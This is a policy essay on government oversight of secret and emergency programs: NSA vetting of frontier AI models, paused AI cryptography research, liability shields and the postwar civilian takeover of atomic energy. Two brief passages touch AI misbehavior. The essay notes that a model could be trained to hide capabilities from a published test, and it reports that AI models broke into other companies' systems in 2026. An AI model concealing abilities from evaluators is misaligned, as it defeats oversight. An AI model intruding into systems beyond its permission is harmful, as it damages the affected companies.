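The NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which grew out of the same program, came under the supervision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 2006. The court meets in secret, but its judges can give orders. The NSA was supposed to check incoming records only against phone numbers that it had reason to suspect of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted to the court that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the agency's alert list, about 11 percent, had met that standard. In response, Judge Reggie Walton required the agency to get the court's approval before searching the records, except in emergencies. He lifted this requirement that September, after the agency had changed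 its procedures.

So overseers with security clearances corrected the phone program, though late and only after the government had reported its own violations. Walton could compare written filings with the rules and refuse the government's requests, while Rockefeller was only briefed and could do little more than keep a record of his concerns in a safe. But the secret court also repeatedly accepted the government's claim that Congress had authorized the program. A public appeals court rejected that claim in 2015, after a leak had allowed opponents to argue against it. The secret court could catch rule violations more easily than bad legal arguments, because nobody before it had a reason to challenge those arguments.

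### Executive Order 14409

The NSA now has a central role in reviewing frontier models. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary vetting, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a "classified benchmarking process" of secret tests that measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Because the threshold depends on cyber ability, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not be covered.

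The order says that the relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" that the order builds. The order also doesn't say what happens if officials still have concerns on day 30. In principle the developer can release the model, but the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that doing so could expose a company to legal and financial retaliation. The June export-control order against Anthropic, ten days later, made that risk easy to imagine.

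The framework was due in early August. De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House had decided to keep it secret. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed. About 100 organizations, chosen without published criteria, had early access to models.

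Governments have good reason to classify the tests themselves. A published benchmark would show attackers what officials worry about, and a developer could train a model to hide the abilities it measures. But much of the process could be public without revealing the tests. De Mooy points out that export rules have long stated openly which strengths of encryption need a license, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. She proposes publishing annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided, along with prompt public notice of any restriction.

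By December the secrecy appeared to cover more than testing. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowed them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not name them or say what legal power it had used. If his account is right, a process the president described as voluntary has been working at least partly as a licensing system. That may have kept dangerous models off the market, and VandeHei approves of the government's approach. But outsiders can't tell whether officials rejected those models for good reasons, or whether they treated every developer alike.

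Congress may not be able to tell either, because the order does not require any report to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that members consider requiring tests by statute, partly because a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to take part. Reviewing a company's model is not a covert action and need not be a special access program. The NSA must keep the intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities, but it is unclear whether testing a commercial product counts as one. De Mooy would require the reviewers to notify an inspector general or Congress if they failed to report publicly. Judging by the phone-records case, such notice would help most if someone outside the NSA could also see the test results and order a change.

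Secret AI programs may also be harder to notice than the atomic bomb project was. Engel realized that something was happening at Oak Ridge because officials would not let him visit. A few dozen people can test or adapt a model in an existing data center, so there may be no forbidden site to arouse suspicion. Members of Congress will also hear fewer rumors from their home districts.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

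In the autumn of 2026, the NSA asked AI companies to stop some of their research. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to VandeHei, they thought they could plausibly break that encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work.

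Anthropic had paused its cryptography research by October and Google by November, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). OpenAI also paused its research. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team working closely with the agency (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026).

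According to Geo News, the news outlet *The Information* reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs. The government announced the discoveries two days later, but its message was confusing. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called them "a significant threat", while a joint notice from three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both notices can be right, since a weakness may be harmless this month and serious next year. But neither identified the affected algorithms, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that by Saturday the government and the companies were coordinating their statements to calm people down.

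In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards. They had told the government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when", and they would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause in the statement, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

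Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend. Banks, hospitals and governments need time to replace their encryption, and a published attack would help criminals before they had finished. The need for secrecy also fades once important systems have moved to the new standards, because the methods then lose most of their value to an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, though much of the internet will take longer. Even after the move, a thief could use the methods to read old messages that someone had copied and stored.

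The case for pausing the research is weaker, although a pause leaves less for a spy to steal. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the story's sources said the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed with the critics, saying the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research because of its strong interest in encryption.

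A pause might also suspend a safety check. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before releasing them. If the pause covers those tests, a company might release a model without knowing whether customers could use it to break a code.

The NSA is considering longer-lasting rules, according to Reuters. Researchers doing sensitive cryptography at AI companies might need security clearances, and the agency might get a first look at any significant finding. The agency has a conflict of interest because it protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, and keeping a weakness secret can help it break them. This time it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected. Under a first-look rule, though, people outside the agency might not know when it had withheld a warning.

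Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei described months of private talks between the administration and the companies, but did not say whether anyone in Congress knew about them. In closed session, the intelligence committees could ask the NSA when it requested the pause, what legal authority it relied on, whether the pause covers safety tests, and what would end it. The agency could answer these questions without revealing a method of attack, so most of the answers could probably be public.

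## Liability shields granted in emergencies

A lawsuit, like a closed hearing, can get answers about a secret program. If a company's product has hurt someone, a judge in a lawsuit can order the company to hand over emails and test results it would never have published. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect AI companies' records to give lawyers "a historic paper trail".

Lawsuits can also prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to avoid causing it. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) notes that AI companies lack the legal protections that shielded web platforms for decades. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defense that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). But courts seldom act before there is a victim, and lawyers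 in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

### Why suppliers want a shield

A liability shield is a law that protects a company from lawsuits over harm its product causes. Congress passed one in August 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers for a program that large, and the makers refused to supply vaccine without insurance. Congress resolved this by letting injured people sue the federal government instead of the makers.

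The makers' reluctance was rational. Suppose a large company expects to earn $20 million from a product the government wants within weeks, but sees a 1 percent chance of having to pay $5 billion in claims. Its expected loss from claims is $50 million, so it should turn the order down, even if the product would probably save thousands of lives. The government could offer a higher price, but few directors would risk the whole company for it.

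The swine flu pandemic feared in 1976 never came, but the vaccine turned out to carry a risk. More than 40 million people had received it by that December, when officials stopped the program because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. About 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid out roughly $90 million.

### Five American shields

| Law | Trigger | Protection | Exceptions | Compensation | End date |
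|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | A federal license or contract for nuclear work | Caps total liability for an accident | Acts of war, workers' compensation and damage to the plant itself fall outside the scheme | Insurance, then a pool that reactor owners pay into | 2065 for new plants |
| Swine flu law (1976) | The national vaccination program | Victims sue the government, not the maker | The government can recover money from a negligent maker | Federal money | Covered only that program |
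| SAFETY Act (2002) | Homeland Security approves an anti-terrorism product, and an attack follows | Caps claims at the seller's required insurance; some products get a further defense | Fraud or willful misconduct in the application defeats the further defense | The seller's insurance | None, but approvals expire after five to eight years unless renewed |
| PREP Act (2005) | A declaration by the health secretary | Bars nearly all claims over vaccines, drugs and devices | Willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury | A federal program | Set in each declaration |
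| FISA Amendments Act (2008) | The attorney general certifies a company's help to the court | Ends lawsuits over surveillance from September 2001 to January 2007 | A judge can reject a certification that lacks substantial evidence | None | Permanent |

The swine flu law shielded companies from lawsuits but left victims with a defendant who could pay. Price-Anderson and the SAFETY Act keep private insurers involved, which preserves some of the pressure that lawsuits would put on companies. Nuclear insurers, for example, inspect the plants they cover.

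The 2008 immunity is the hardest to defend as a way of getting suppliers to act quickly, because the telephone companies had already helped with President Bush's warrantless surveillance. Customers had filed about 40 lawsuits over it. Supporters argued that the companies had relied on official assurances, and that companies would hesitate to help in the next crisis if Congress let these lawsuits ruin them. That may be true, but a company's hesitation over a legally doubtful request is also a check on the government. A judge dismissed the lawsuits in 2009, so they never led to a ruling on whether the companies had broken the law.

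### One claim under the PREP Act

Suppose a pharmacist gave a woman a COVID-19 vaccine on 1 March 2021, and she developed serious heart inflammation that month. Ordinarily she could sue the manufacturer over its warnings, or the pharmacy if it had stored the vaccine badly. The health secretary's declaration protects the manufacturer and the pharmacy from such lawsuits, along with the distributor, the pharmacist and the officials who planned the vaccinations.

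She could sue only for willful misconduct. She would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm would very likely outweigh the benefit. Recklessness would not be enough. If federal drug regulators oversaw the manufacturer's conduct, she would generally lose unless the government had already taken enforcement action over it. Before suing, she would also have to apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, the only remedy for everyone else, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023).

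She had until 1 March 2022 to file a claim with the program. She would need medical records and "compelling, reliable, valid" evidence that the vaccine directly caused the injury. Falling ill soon after vaccination would not be enough. If she won, the program would pay for medical bills and lost income that nobody else had covered, but it would not compensate her for pain. She could ask the agency to reconsider a denial but could not appeal to a court.

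HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), from the health agency that runs the program, gives the results for all COVID-19 claims up to 1 June 2026:

| Outcome | Claims | Share of claims filed |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 | 100% |
| Still undecided | 6,745 | 48% |
| Denied: medical records missing | 2,944 | 21% |
| Denied: filed too late | 2,633 | 19% |
| Denied: proof insufficient or injury not covered | 1,457 | 10% |
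| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 264 | 2% |
| Found eligible | 109 | 1% |

Of the 109 people with eligible claims, 60 had received money. Another 45 were waiting for the agency to calculate their benefits, and four had no expenses that the program would cover.

The success rate does not measure how many people the vaccines injured, since anyone who fell ill after a vaccination could file a claim. But three-quarters of the denials were for missing records or late filing. Of the 1,566 claims decided on medical grounds, about 7 percent succeeded.

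The program was also far too small for a pandemic. It received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 COVID-19 claims, according to *COVID-19*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. By February 2023, two years after mass vaccination began, it had not paid any COVID-19 claims. Some payments for earlier vaccines were tiny. HRSA (2025) lists one of $30.93 for a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, perhaps because other insurance had paid most of the bills. A shield takes effect on the day an official signs the declaration, but a compensation program needs staff and money before it can replace lawsuits.

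### Section 707 of the Defense Production Act

Section 707 of the DPA protects a company from "damages or penalties" for anything that results "directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the act. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that this lets a contractor fill a rated order first without owing damages to customers whose orders it delays. Under the U.S. Code, the protection holds even if a court later declares the order invalid. Congress exempted section 707 from the act's sunset clause, so it stayed in force when most of the act lapsed on 30 September 2025.

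Section 707's effect is less clear when a company's product injures someone. During the Vietnam War, the government used the act to make chemical companies produce Agent Orange, a herbicide that veterans later blamed for cancer and other illnesses. The companies settled the veterans' lawsuit for $180 million in 1984. Two of them then sued the government for reimbursement and lost in the Supreme Court in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). The Court read section 707 as a defense that a company can raise when it is sued, not as a promise to cover its losses.

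Suppose the Pentagon used the DPA to make a developer supply a model without its usual ban on autonomous weapons, and a drone running the model killed an American contractor by mistake. The developer would argue that the death resulted from compliance, since its own terms would have prevented this use. The contractor's family would answer that the order only removed a contract term, and that the error came from a flaw the model already had. The word "indirectly" in section 707 helps the developer, but no court has clearly decided whether the section covers injuries of this kind.

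The developer might also use the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A developer that had publicly objected to removing the limits would meet the warning requirement. The specifications requirement would be harder to meet, because nobody can specify precisely how a general-purpose model will behave. The family probably could not sue the government, which is immune from claims over combat in wartime, so they might receive no compensation.

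Section 707 also weakens a developer's reasons to resist. Fear of lawsuits is one of the few commercial reasons to keep a safety limit, and an order may remove it. A company that signs a new contract under threat has a weaker claim to protection, because it may have no order to comply with. A developer that has decided to concede might therefore ask the government for a formal order. Even with an order, ordinary liability would still apply if the developer sold the unrestricted model to other customers.

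### How long the shields have lasted

Congress meant Price-Anderson to last ten years, until insurers had enough experience of nuclear power to price the risk. It renewed the act in 1965, 1975, 1988, 2003, 2005 and 2024, most recently for 40 years. Unless Congress acts again, new plants will qualify for the protection until 2065, 108 years after it began. When the act lapsed in 2002, existing plants kept their coverage.

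The Price-Anderson Act's terms have improved for victims. In 1957 the act provided $560 million for an accident, most of it federal money. Reactor owners have since taken over the government's share, and the total is now more than $16 billion. Congress intended the act as temporary help for the industry but has renewed it repeatedly. Each renewal gave Congress a chance to make the industry pay more, which a permanent shield would not have done.

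The liability shield for COVID-19 has also lasted longer than the emergency. The national emergency and the separate public health emergency both ended in spring 2023, but in December 2024 the health secretary extended the PREP Act declaration until the end of 2029. Earlier secretaries also extended declarations on pandemic influenza and anthrax that date from 2007 and 2008. One argument for the COVID-19 extension is that pharmacies still give the vaccines, but most other vaccines in routine use fall under an older compensation program that is more generous than the PREP Act's.

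The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share information about cyberattacks with each other or the government. It expired in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, the latest of which ends on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that 35 groups wanted a ten-year extension because, they said, AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. The House included a ten-year extension in its defense bill, but the Senate's version has none.

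The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. In return for a long renewal, he wants a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The sunset clause has mainly given him leverage over a different issue, and has led to little debate about whether the shield works.

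The lapse was a small test of whether companies need the protection, but it was too short to settle the question. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, said he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from joining. Existing members may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to protect them retroactively, as one Senate bill would have done.

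### Proposals for AI

Several early proposals offered AI developers a liability shield in return for a safety measure. The RISE Act, which Senator Lummis of Wyoming introduced in 2025, would make developers immune from claims over certain errors if they disclosed how they built and instructed the model. They would have to publish the hidden instructions it receives, any "constitution" that guided its training, and the rules they gave to human raters.

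Under California's SB 813, private outside auditors would certify AI models, and certification would broadly shield a model's owner from claims for personal injury or property damage. The newsletter materialtech objected that this "effectively removes the primary incentive" to make a system safe before release. The certifiers would then have to press developers to make their systems safe, which would be difficult if developers could switch to a more lenient certifier.

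Illinois' SB 3444 goes furthest because it concerns catastrophic harm. OpenAI backed the bill (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). It would protect developers that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a developer that was merely careless could escape liability. Developers would need a safety and security protocol, but PPC Land found an exception for a new model if the developer, judging its own product, does not "reasonably foresee any material difference" from one it has already evaluated.

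After AI models began breaking into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, proposals shifted toward more liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. In October Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Florida's attorney general proposed fines and payments to victims when chatbots take part in crimes.

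This reverses the pattern of 1976, probably because the government did not urgently need anything from the companies. It would in a war, and developers could then ask for a liability shield, as the vaccine makers did.

The Trump administration has been less consistent. In the autumn officials argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, although legal experts were unsure that existing law was strong enough (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On 9 October the president's AI task force said it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Five weeks later it urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that companies would report more (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The meeting was not public, so this account relies on an unnamed official.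 The advice concerns enforcement by agencies, so victims could presumably still sue.

### Does a conditional shield make AI safer?

The company in the earlier example faces a 1 percent chance of paying $5 billion. If a $2 million test would halve that chance, it would cut expected claims from $50 million to $25 million, so a company that can be sued has good reason to run it. Under an unconditional shield, running the test saves the company nothing. If the shield depends on the test, the company will run it to avoid the claims altogether. This argument for a conditional shield is strongest for companies that underestimate their own risks, since they may ignore the threat of a lawsuit but can still follow a list of requirements.

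But suppose the engineers then find a $3 million fix that would lower the chance from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. The fix would prevent $20 million in expected claims against a company without a shield, but the shielded company has already met its condition and gains nothing from it. This matters a great deal for AI, because a new model may have dangers that nobody foresaw when legislators or auditors wrote the condition.

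A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would instead make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had taken reasonable care, as the law already does for people who use explosives. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when they have no access to the evidence inside a laboratory. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the model.

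Strict liability would solve the problem of proof, but a company might still be unable to pay. If the company in the example were worth only $500 million, it could lose no more than that. The test would then save it $2.5 million, barely more than the test costs, and the $3 million fix would save it only $2 million. No developer could pay for the worst catastrophes that people fear from AI, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for those risks. Compulsory insurance, as under Price-Anderson, would help by giving someone with more money a reason to inspect the developer's work.

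Immunity for reporting an incident is easier to defend than immunity for causing one. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA have usually avoided a penalty, though accidents and crimes do not qualify. The reports have helped regulators find hazards before they caused a crash. The task force's November advice is closer to this arrangement than to the Illinois bill, provided that agencies limit the protection to companies that report quickly and fix the problem. Agencies could test it by publishing how many incidents companies reported in the 12 months before and after the change, and how many reports led to a fix. If the numbers barely rose, agencies would have little reason to extend the protection for a second year.

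## How atomic energy returned to civilian control after 1945

The nuclear industry that Congress shielded from lawsuits in 1957 grew out of the Manhattan Project, which the Army had run in secret. Within 17 months of Japan's surrender in August 1945, a civilian commission had taken over the project and a new congressional committee was overseeing it. Of all cases, this one comes closest to showing how a secret wartime technology program can pass to civilian control. Some checks on the program came almost immediately, but others took decades.

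### The May-Johnson bill

Secretary of War Stimson's advisers wrote a draft law in July 1945, before the public knew the bomb existed. The draft would have given the military a strong presence on a nine-member commission, according to a Department of Energy history. On 3 October, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a version that the Army had helped write, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. President Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly.

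The May-Johnson bill proposed a nominally civilian commission whose members would serve part-time and leave the daily work to an administrator and a deputy. Military officers could hold both jobs. Anyone who broke the commission's security rules could go to prison for up to ten years.

May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. General Groves and Vannevar Bush testified that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power. Many of the project's scientists were furious. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and others called the single day a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. They went to Washington to lobby Congress, and May agreed to a second day on 18 October.

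Scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge argued in a petition that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its security rules could hide the actions people wanted to criticize. In November the scientists formed a national federation. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation sided with them, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

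### McMahon's bill and the Vandenberg amendment

In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg had already held up the May-Johnson bill. He wanted a joint committee to study atomic energy. Atomic Archive records that his attempt failed, but Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, got the Senate to create a special committee and became its chair. Its members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics from scientists. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, which put five full-time civilians in charge.

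Truman backed most of this approach in a letter of 1 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946). He wanted a commission "composed exclusively of civilians", a government monopoly on fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel a bomb), and freedom for independent research.

Two weeks later, news broke that Soviet spies in Canada had obtained information about the bomb. Congress then toughened the bill, changing a section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control". Vandenberg also won an amendment creating a Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult on anything the committee considered military. The officers had no vote on the commission's decisions, but if they objected to one, they could take it to the secretary of war or the navy, who could take it to the president.

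The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The House passed it on 20 July, after adding a military member to the commission, but Time reported that Vandenberg and other senators made the House back down. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

The commission first met in November, and the Army kept the project running until the commission was ready. At midnight on 31 December, an executive order transferred the project to the commission. The project employed more than 5,000 people directly and more than 50,000 through contractors, according to the Atomic Energy Commission (1947).

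### Why the transfer succeeded

The Army was less reluctant to give up control than the fight over the bill suggests. Groves had expected a largely civilian commission to take over soon after the war, according to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*. The dispute was mostly about how much power officers would keep and how much research would stay secret. So the case is weak evidence that public pressure can take a program away from a military determined to keep it.

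Still, the campaign changed the law, and the timing helped. During the war, Groves could answer almost any question by saying that delay would cost lives. By October 1945 he could no longer use that argument against a second day of hearings. The program was also public by then. In July 1945 some of the same scientists had petitioned Truman about using the bomb on Japan, but they could not take their case to a newspaper. After Hiroshima they could, and they knew enough to contradict Groves on technical points.

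Rivalry in Congress also helped. The May-Johnson bill had gone to the military affairs committees, which were used to working with the Army. Vandenberg and McMahon both wanted a new committee to handle atomic energy, and McMahon made his reputation by leading one.

The Army also lacked a permanent legal basis for the project. Its special contracting powers came from a 1941 law that would expire six months after the war, and no peacetime statute allowed it to run an atomic industry. Today a national emergency continues if Congress does nothing, but in 1946 Congress had to pass a law, which gave opponents of the Army's version a chance to write a different one. *Presidential Executive Order 9816 Providing for the Transfer of Properties and Personnel* (Meade, 2016) still let the civilian commission use the Army's wartime contracting powers for the contracts it inherited.

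### Secret by default

Secrecy was the biggest wartime restriction to survive. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to publish.

Restricted data is secret until an official releases it, whereas other information is ordinarily public until an official classifies it. Lawyers therefore call restricted data "born secret". On a literal reading of the law, a physicist who had never worked for the government and thought of a better bomb design at home could not lawfully share it. Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

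According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, which the scientists founded in 1945 under another name, Congress continued the project's "comprehensive, rigid controls" on information. The history also describes the 1946 act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a program for restricting information. The controls remain in the current version of the law, U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act* (2025).

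The courts have barely tested the rules that make information about nuclear weapons secret by default. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author had worked from public sources. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar material. No higher court decided whether the rules are constitutional.

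### A commission that supervised itself

The 1946 act imposed some checks on the commission. Courts could review its actions, and it had to report to Congress twice a year. It could produce bombs only with the president's approval, which it had to obtain at least once a year. Before the commission licensed a new civilian use of atomic energy, it had to send Congress a report and wait 90 days.

Nobody outside the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for safety. The commission owned the fissionable material and almost all the plants that made it, built the bombs, and paid for much of the research. It also wrote the safety rules for all this work, so a strict rule could slow its own plants. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let it adopt whatever rules it might "deem necessary or desirable".

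The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled nearly all atomic energy matters in Congress. It had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of the nine from one party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could subpoena witnesses and hire its own experts. This gave Congress far more oversight than it had in 1944, when only seven or eight members knew what they were funding.

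The arrangement also had a drawback. All bills mainly about atomic energy went to the same 18 people, who pressed for more nuclear material and more weapons under both parties. Skeptical members of other committees had little chance to hold hearings or amend a bill. But the joint committee also held long public hearings in 1957 on the dangers of fallout from bomb tests.

It never exposed one of the program's worst abuses. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Army and then for the commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how much of it the body retains. Almost none of the patients knew they were part of an experiment. In April 1947 a commission official, Colonel O. G. Haywood, wrote that documents about human experiments should be kept secret if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

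A secrecy rule meant to keep bomb designs from the Soviet Union helped a civilian agency avoid lawsuits over the injections for almost half a century. Reports of the injections appeared in the 1970s, and a House subcommittee described them in 1986, but they attracted wide attention only in November 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome identified some of the patients in *The Albuquerque Tribune*. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium.

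### The checks that came later

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under a federal license and gave people who might be affected by a license the right to a hearing. But the Atomic Energy Commission was now promoting a private industry as well as regulating it. During the 1960s, critics increasingly complained that the commission's rules on radiation and reactor safety were too weak. In 1971 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the commission had not properly followed the new law on environmental reviews.

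Congress split the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian safety, and a separate agency took over weapons and research. Congress abolished the joint committee in August 1977, after other committees had absorbed most of its work.

| Check | When it arrived | Years after Japan's surrender |
|---|---|---|
| A congressional committee with a right to full information | August 1946 | 1 |
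| Civilian management | January 1947 | 1 |
| Hearings on reactor licenses | August 1954 | 9 |
| Full environmental review, after a court ruling | July 1971 | 26 |
| A separate safety regulator | January 1975 | 29 |
| Oversight by several committees | August 1977 | 32 |
| Wide public knowledge of the plutonium injections | November 1993 | 48 |

The war does not explain all of these delays. Congress did not require environmental reviews of any federal agency until 1970, so the commission was only slightly behind the rest of the government. Most of these checks were also new, because there had been no atomic industry to regulate before the war. The secrecy is better evidence for the ratchet view, because physicists who could publish whatever they learned about fission before the war needed the government's permission for much of it afterwards.

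Civilian custody of the bombs did not last either. The 1946 act let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Truman first did so in April 1951, during the Korean War, when he sent the Air Force the nuclear cores for nine bombs. By the late 1960s the military held nearly the whole stockpile.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who compare AI with the Manhattan Project are usually thinking of its speed and scale. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar program to build AI as capable as humans across all fields. It also recommended giving the program the highest priority rating for government orders under the Defense Production Act. A year later Trump compared the Genesis Mission, his plan to use AI in scientific research, with the wartime project. The 1946 transfer to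 civilian control is relevant to a later stage, when a government that has taken control of AI development in a crisis has to decide whether to give it up.

A government that took over AI development in an emergency would face a different ownership problem. Truman could transfer the atomic program by signing an order because the government already owned nearly all of it, and nobody was in a position to demand the return of Oak Ridge. Private companies built today's frontier models and still own them. That might make government control easier to reverse, since a company whose models the government had taken over would have lawyers, money and a strong reason to demand them back.

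AI is also in commercial use, with more than a billion users. In 1946 Congress could ban private ownership of fissionable material and make a whole field secret without disrupting much existing business. Making AI research secret by default would affect thousands of companies and universities, which would probably fight it. A narrower rule is easier to imagine. The NSA is considering clearances and a first-look rule for AI cryptography, which resemble the restricted-data system but cover only one field. The agency may need a new statute to make them binding, and Congress could then add an expiry date and an outside reviewer, which restricted data lacked in 1946.

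The most serious limit of the comparison with AI is that no surrender would mark the end of a race to build better AI. Japan's surrender gave the Army, the scientists and Congress the same date from which to argue that wartime rules should end. They then had only a short time before the Cold War hardened. If Congress had still been debating the bill in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, it might well have rejected an all-civilian commission. Congress could write a calendar end date into any law that lets the government take control of AI development. The 1941 war powers law tied its expiry to the end of the war, but a calendar date would be safer for AI because no official would have to declare the race over.

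## Do suspended checks return?

Civilian managers took over the atomic program soon after the war, but the wartime secrecy stayed. Whether that counts as a return to normal depends on the definition. Under a strict definition, a check has returned if the same check is working again, at about its old strength, within a stated time. Suppose a government suspends outside testing of AI models. Bringing in a voluntary questionnaire later would not count as a return of testing, and restoring the tests after ten years would be too late for the models released in between.

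One year is a reasonable limit. It can run from the end of the crisis or, if that date is unclear, from the first expiry date the legislature set.

Ending an emergency declaration does not necessarily restore the checks suspended during it. The COVID-19 emergencies ended in 2023, but the liability shield for vaccine makers continued. A declaration can also outlast the powers it supported. Trump ended his emergency tariffs on 20 February 2026, the day the Supreme Court ruled against them. A month later he renewed the emergency behind his worldwide tariffs for another year, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*.

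### US emergencies since 1976

The list shows 91 declarations by 24 June 2026. Counting an emergency as in force if a president declared or renewed it within the previous year gives these totals:

| Status on 24 June 2026 | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| In force | 47 |
| Ended by a president | 32 |
| Lapsed because no president renewed them | 5 |
| Ended by Congress | 1 |
| Unclear | 6 |

The six unclear cases date from 2024 and 2025, and the list records no renewal for any of them.

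The median age of the 47 emergencies still in force is 11.2 years, the age of the one President Obama declared on 1 April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. If the six emergencies whose status is unclear were also in force, the median would fall to 7.6 years.

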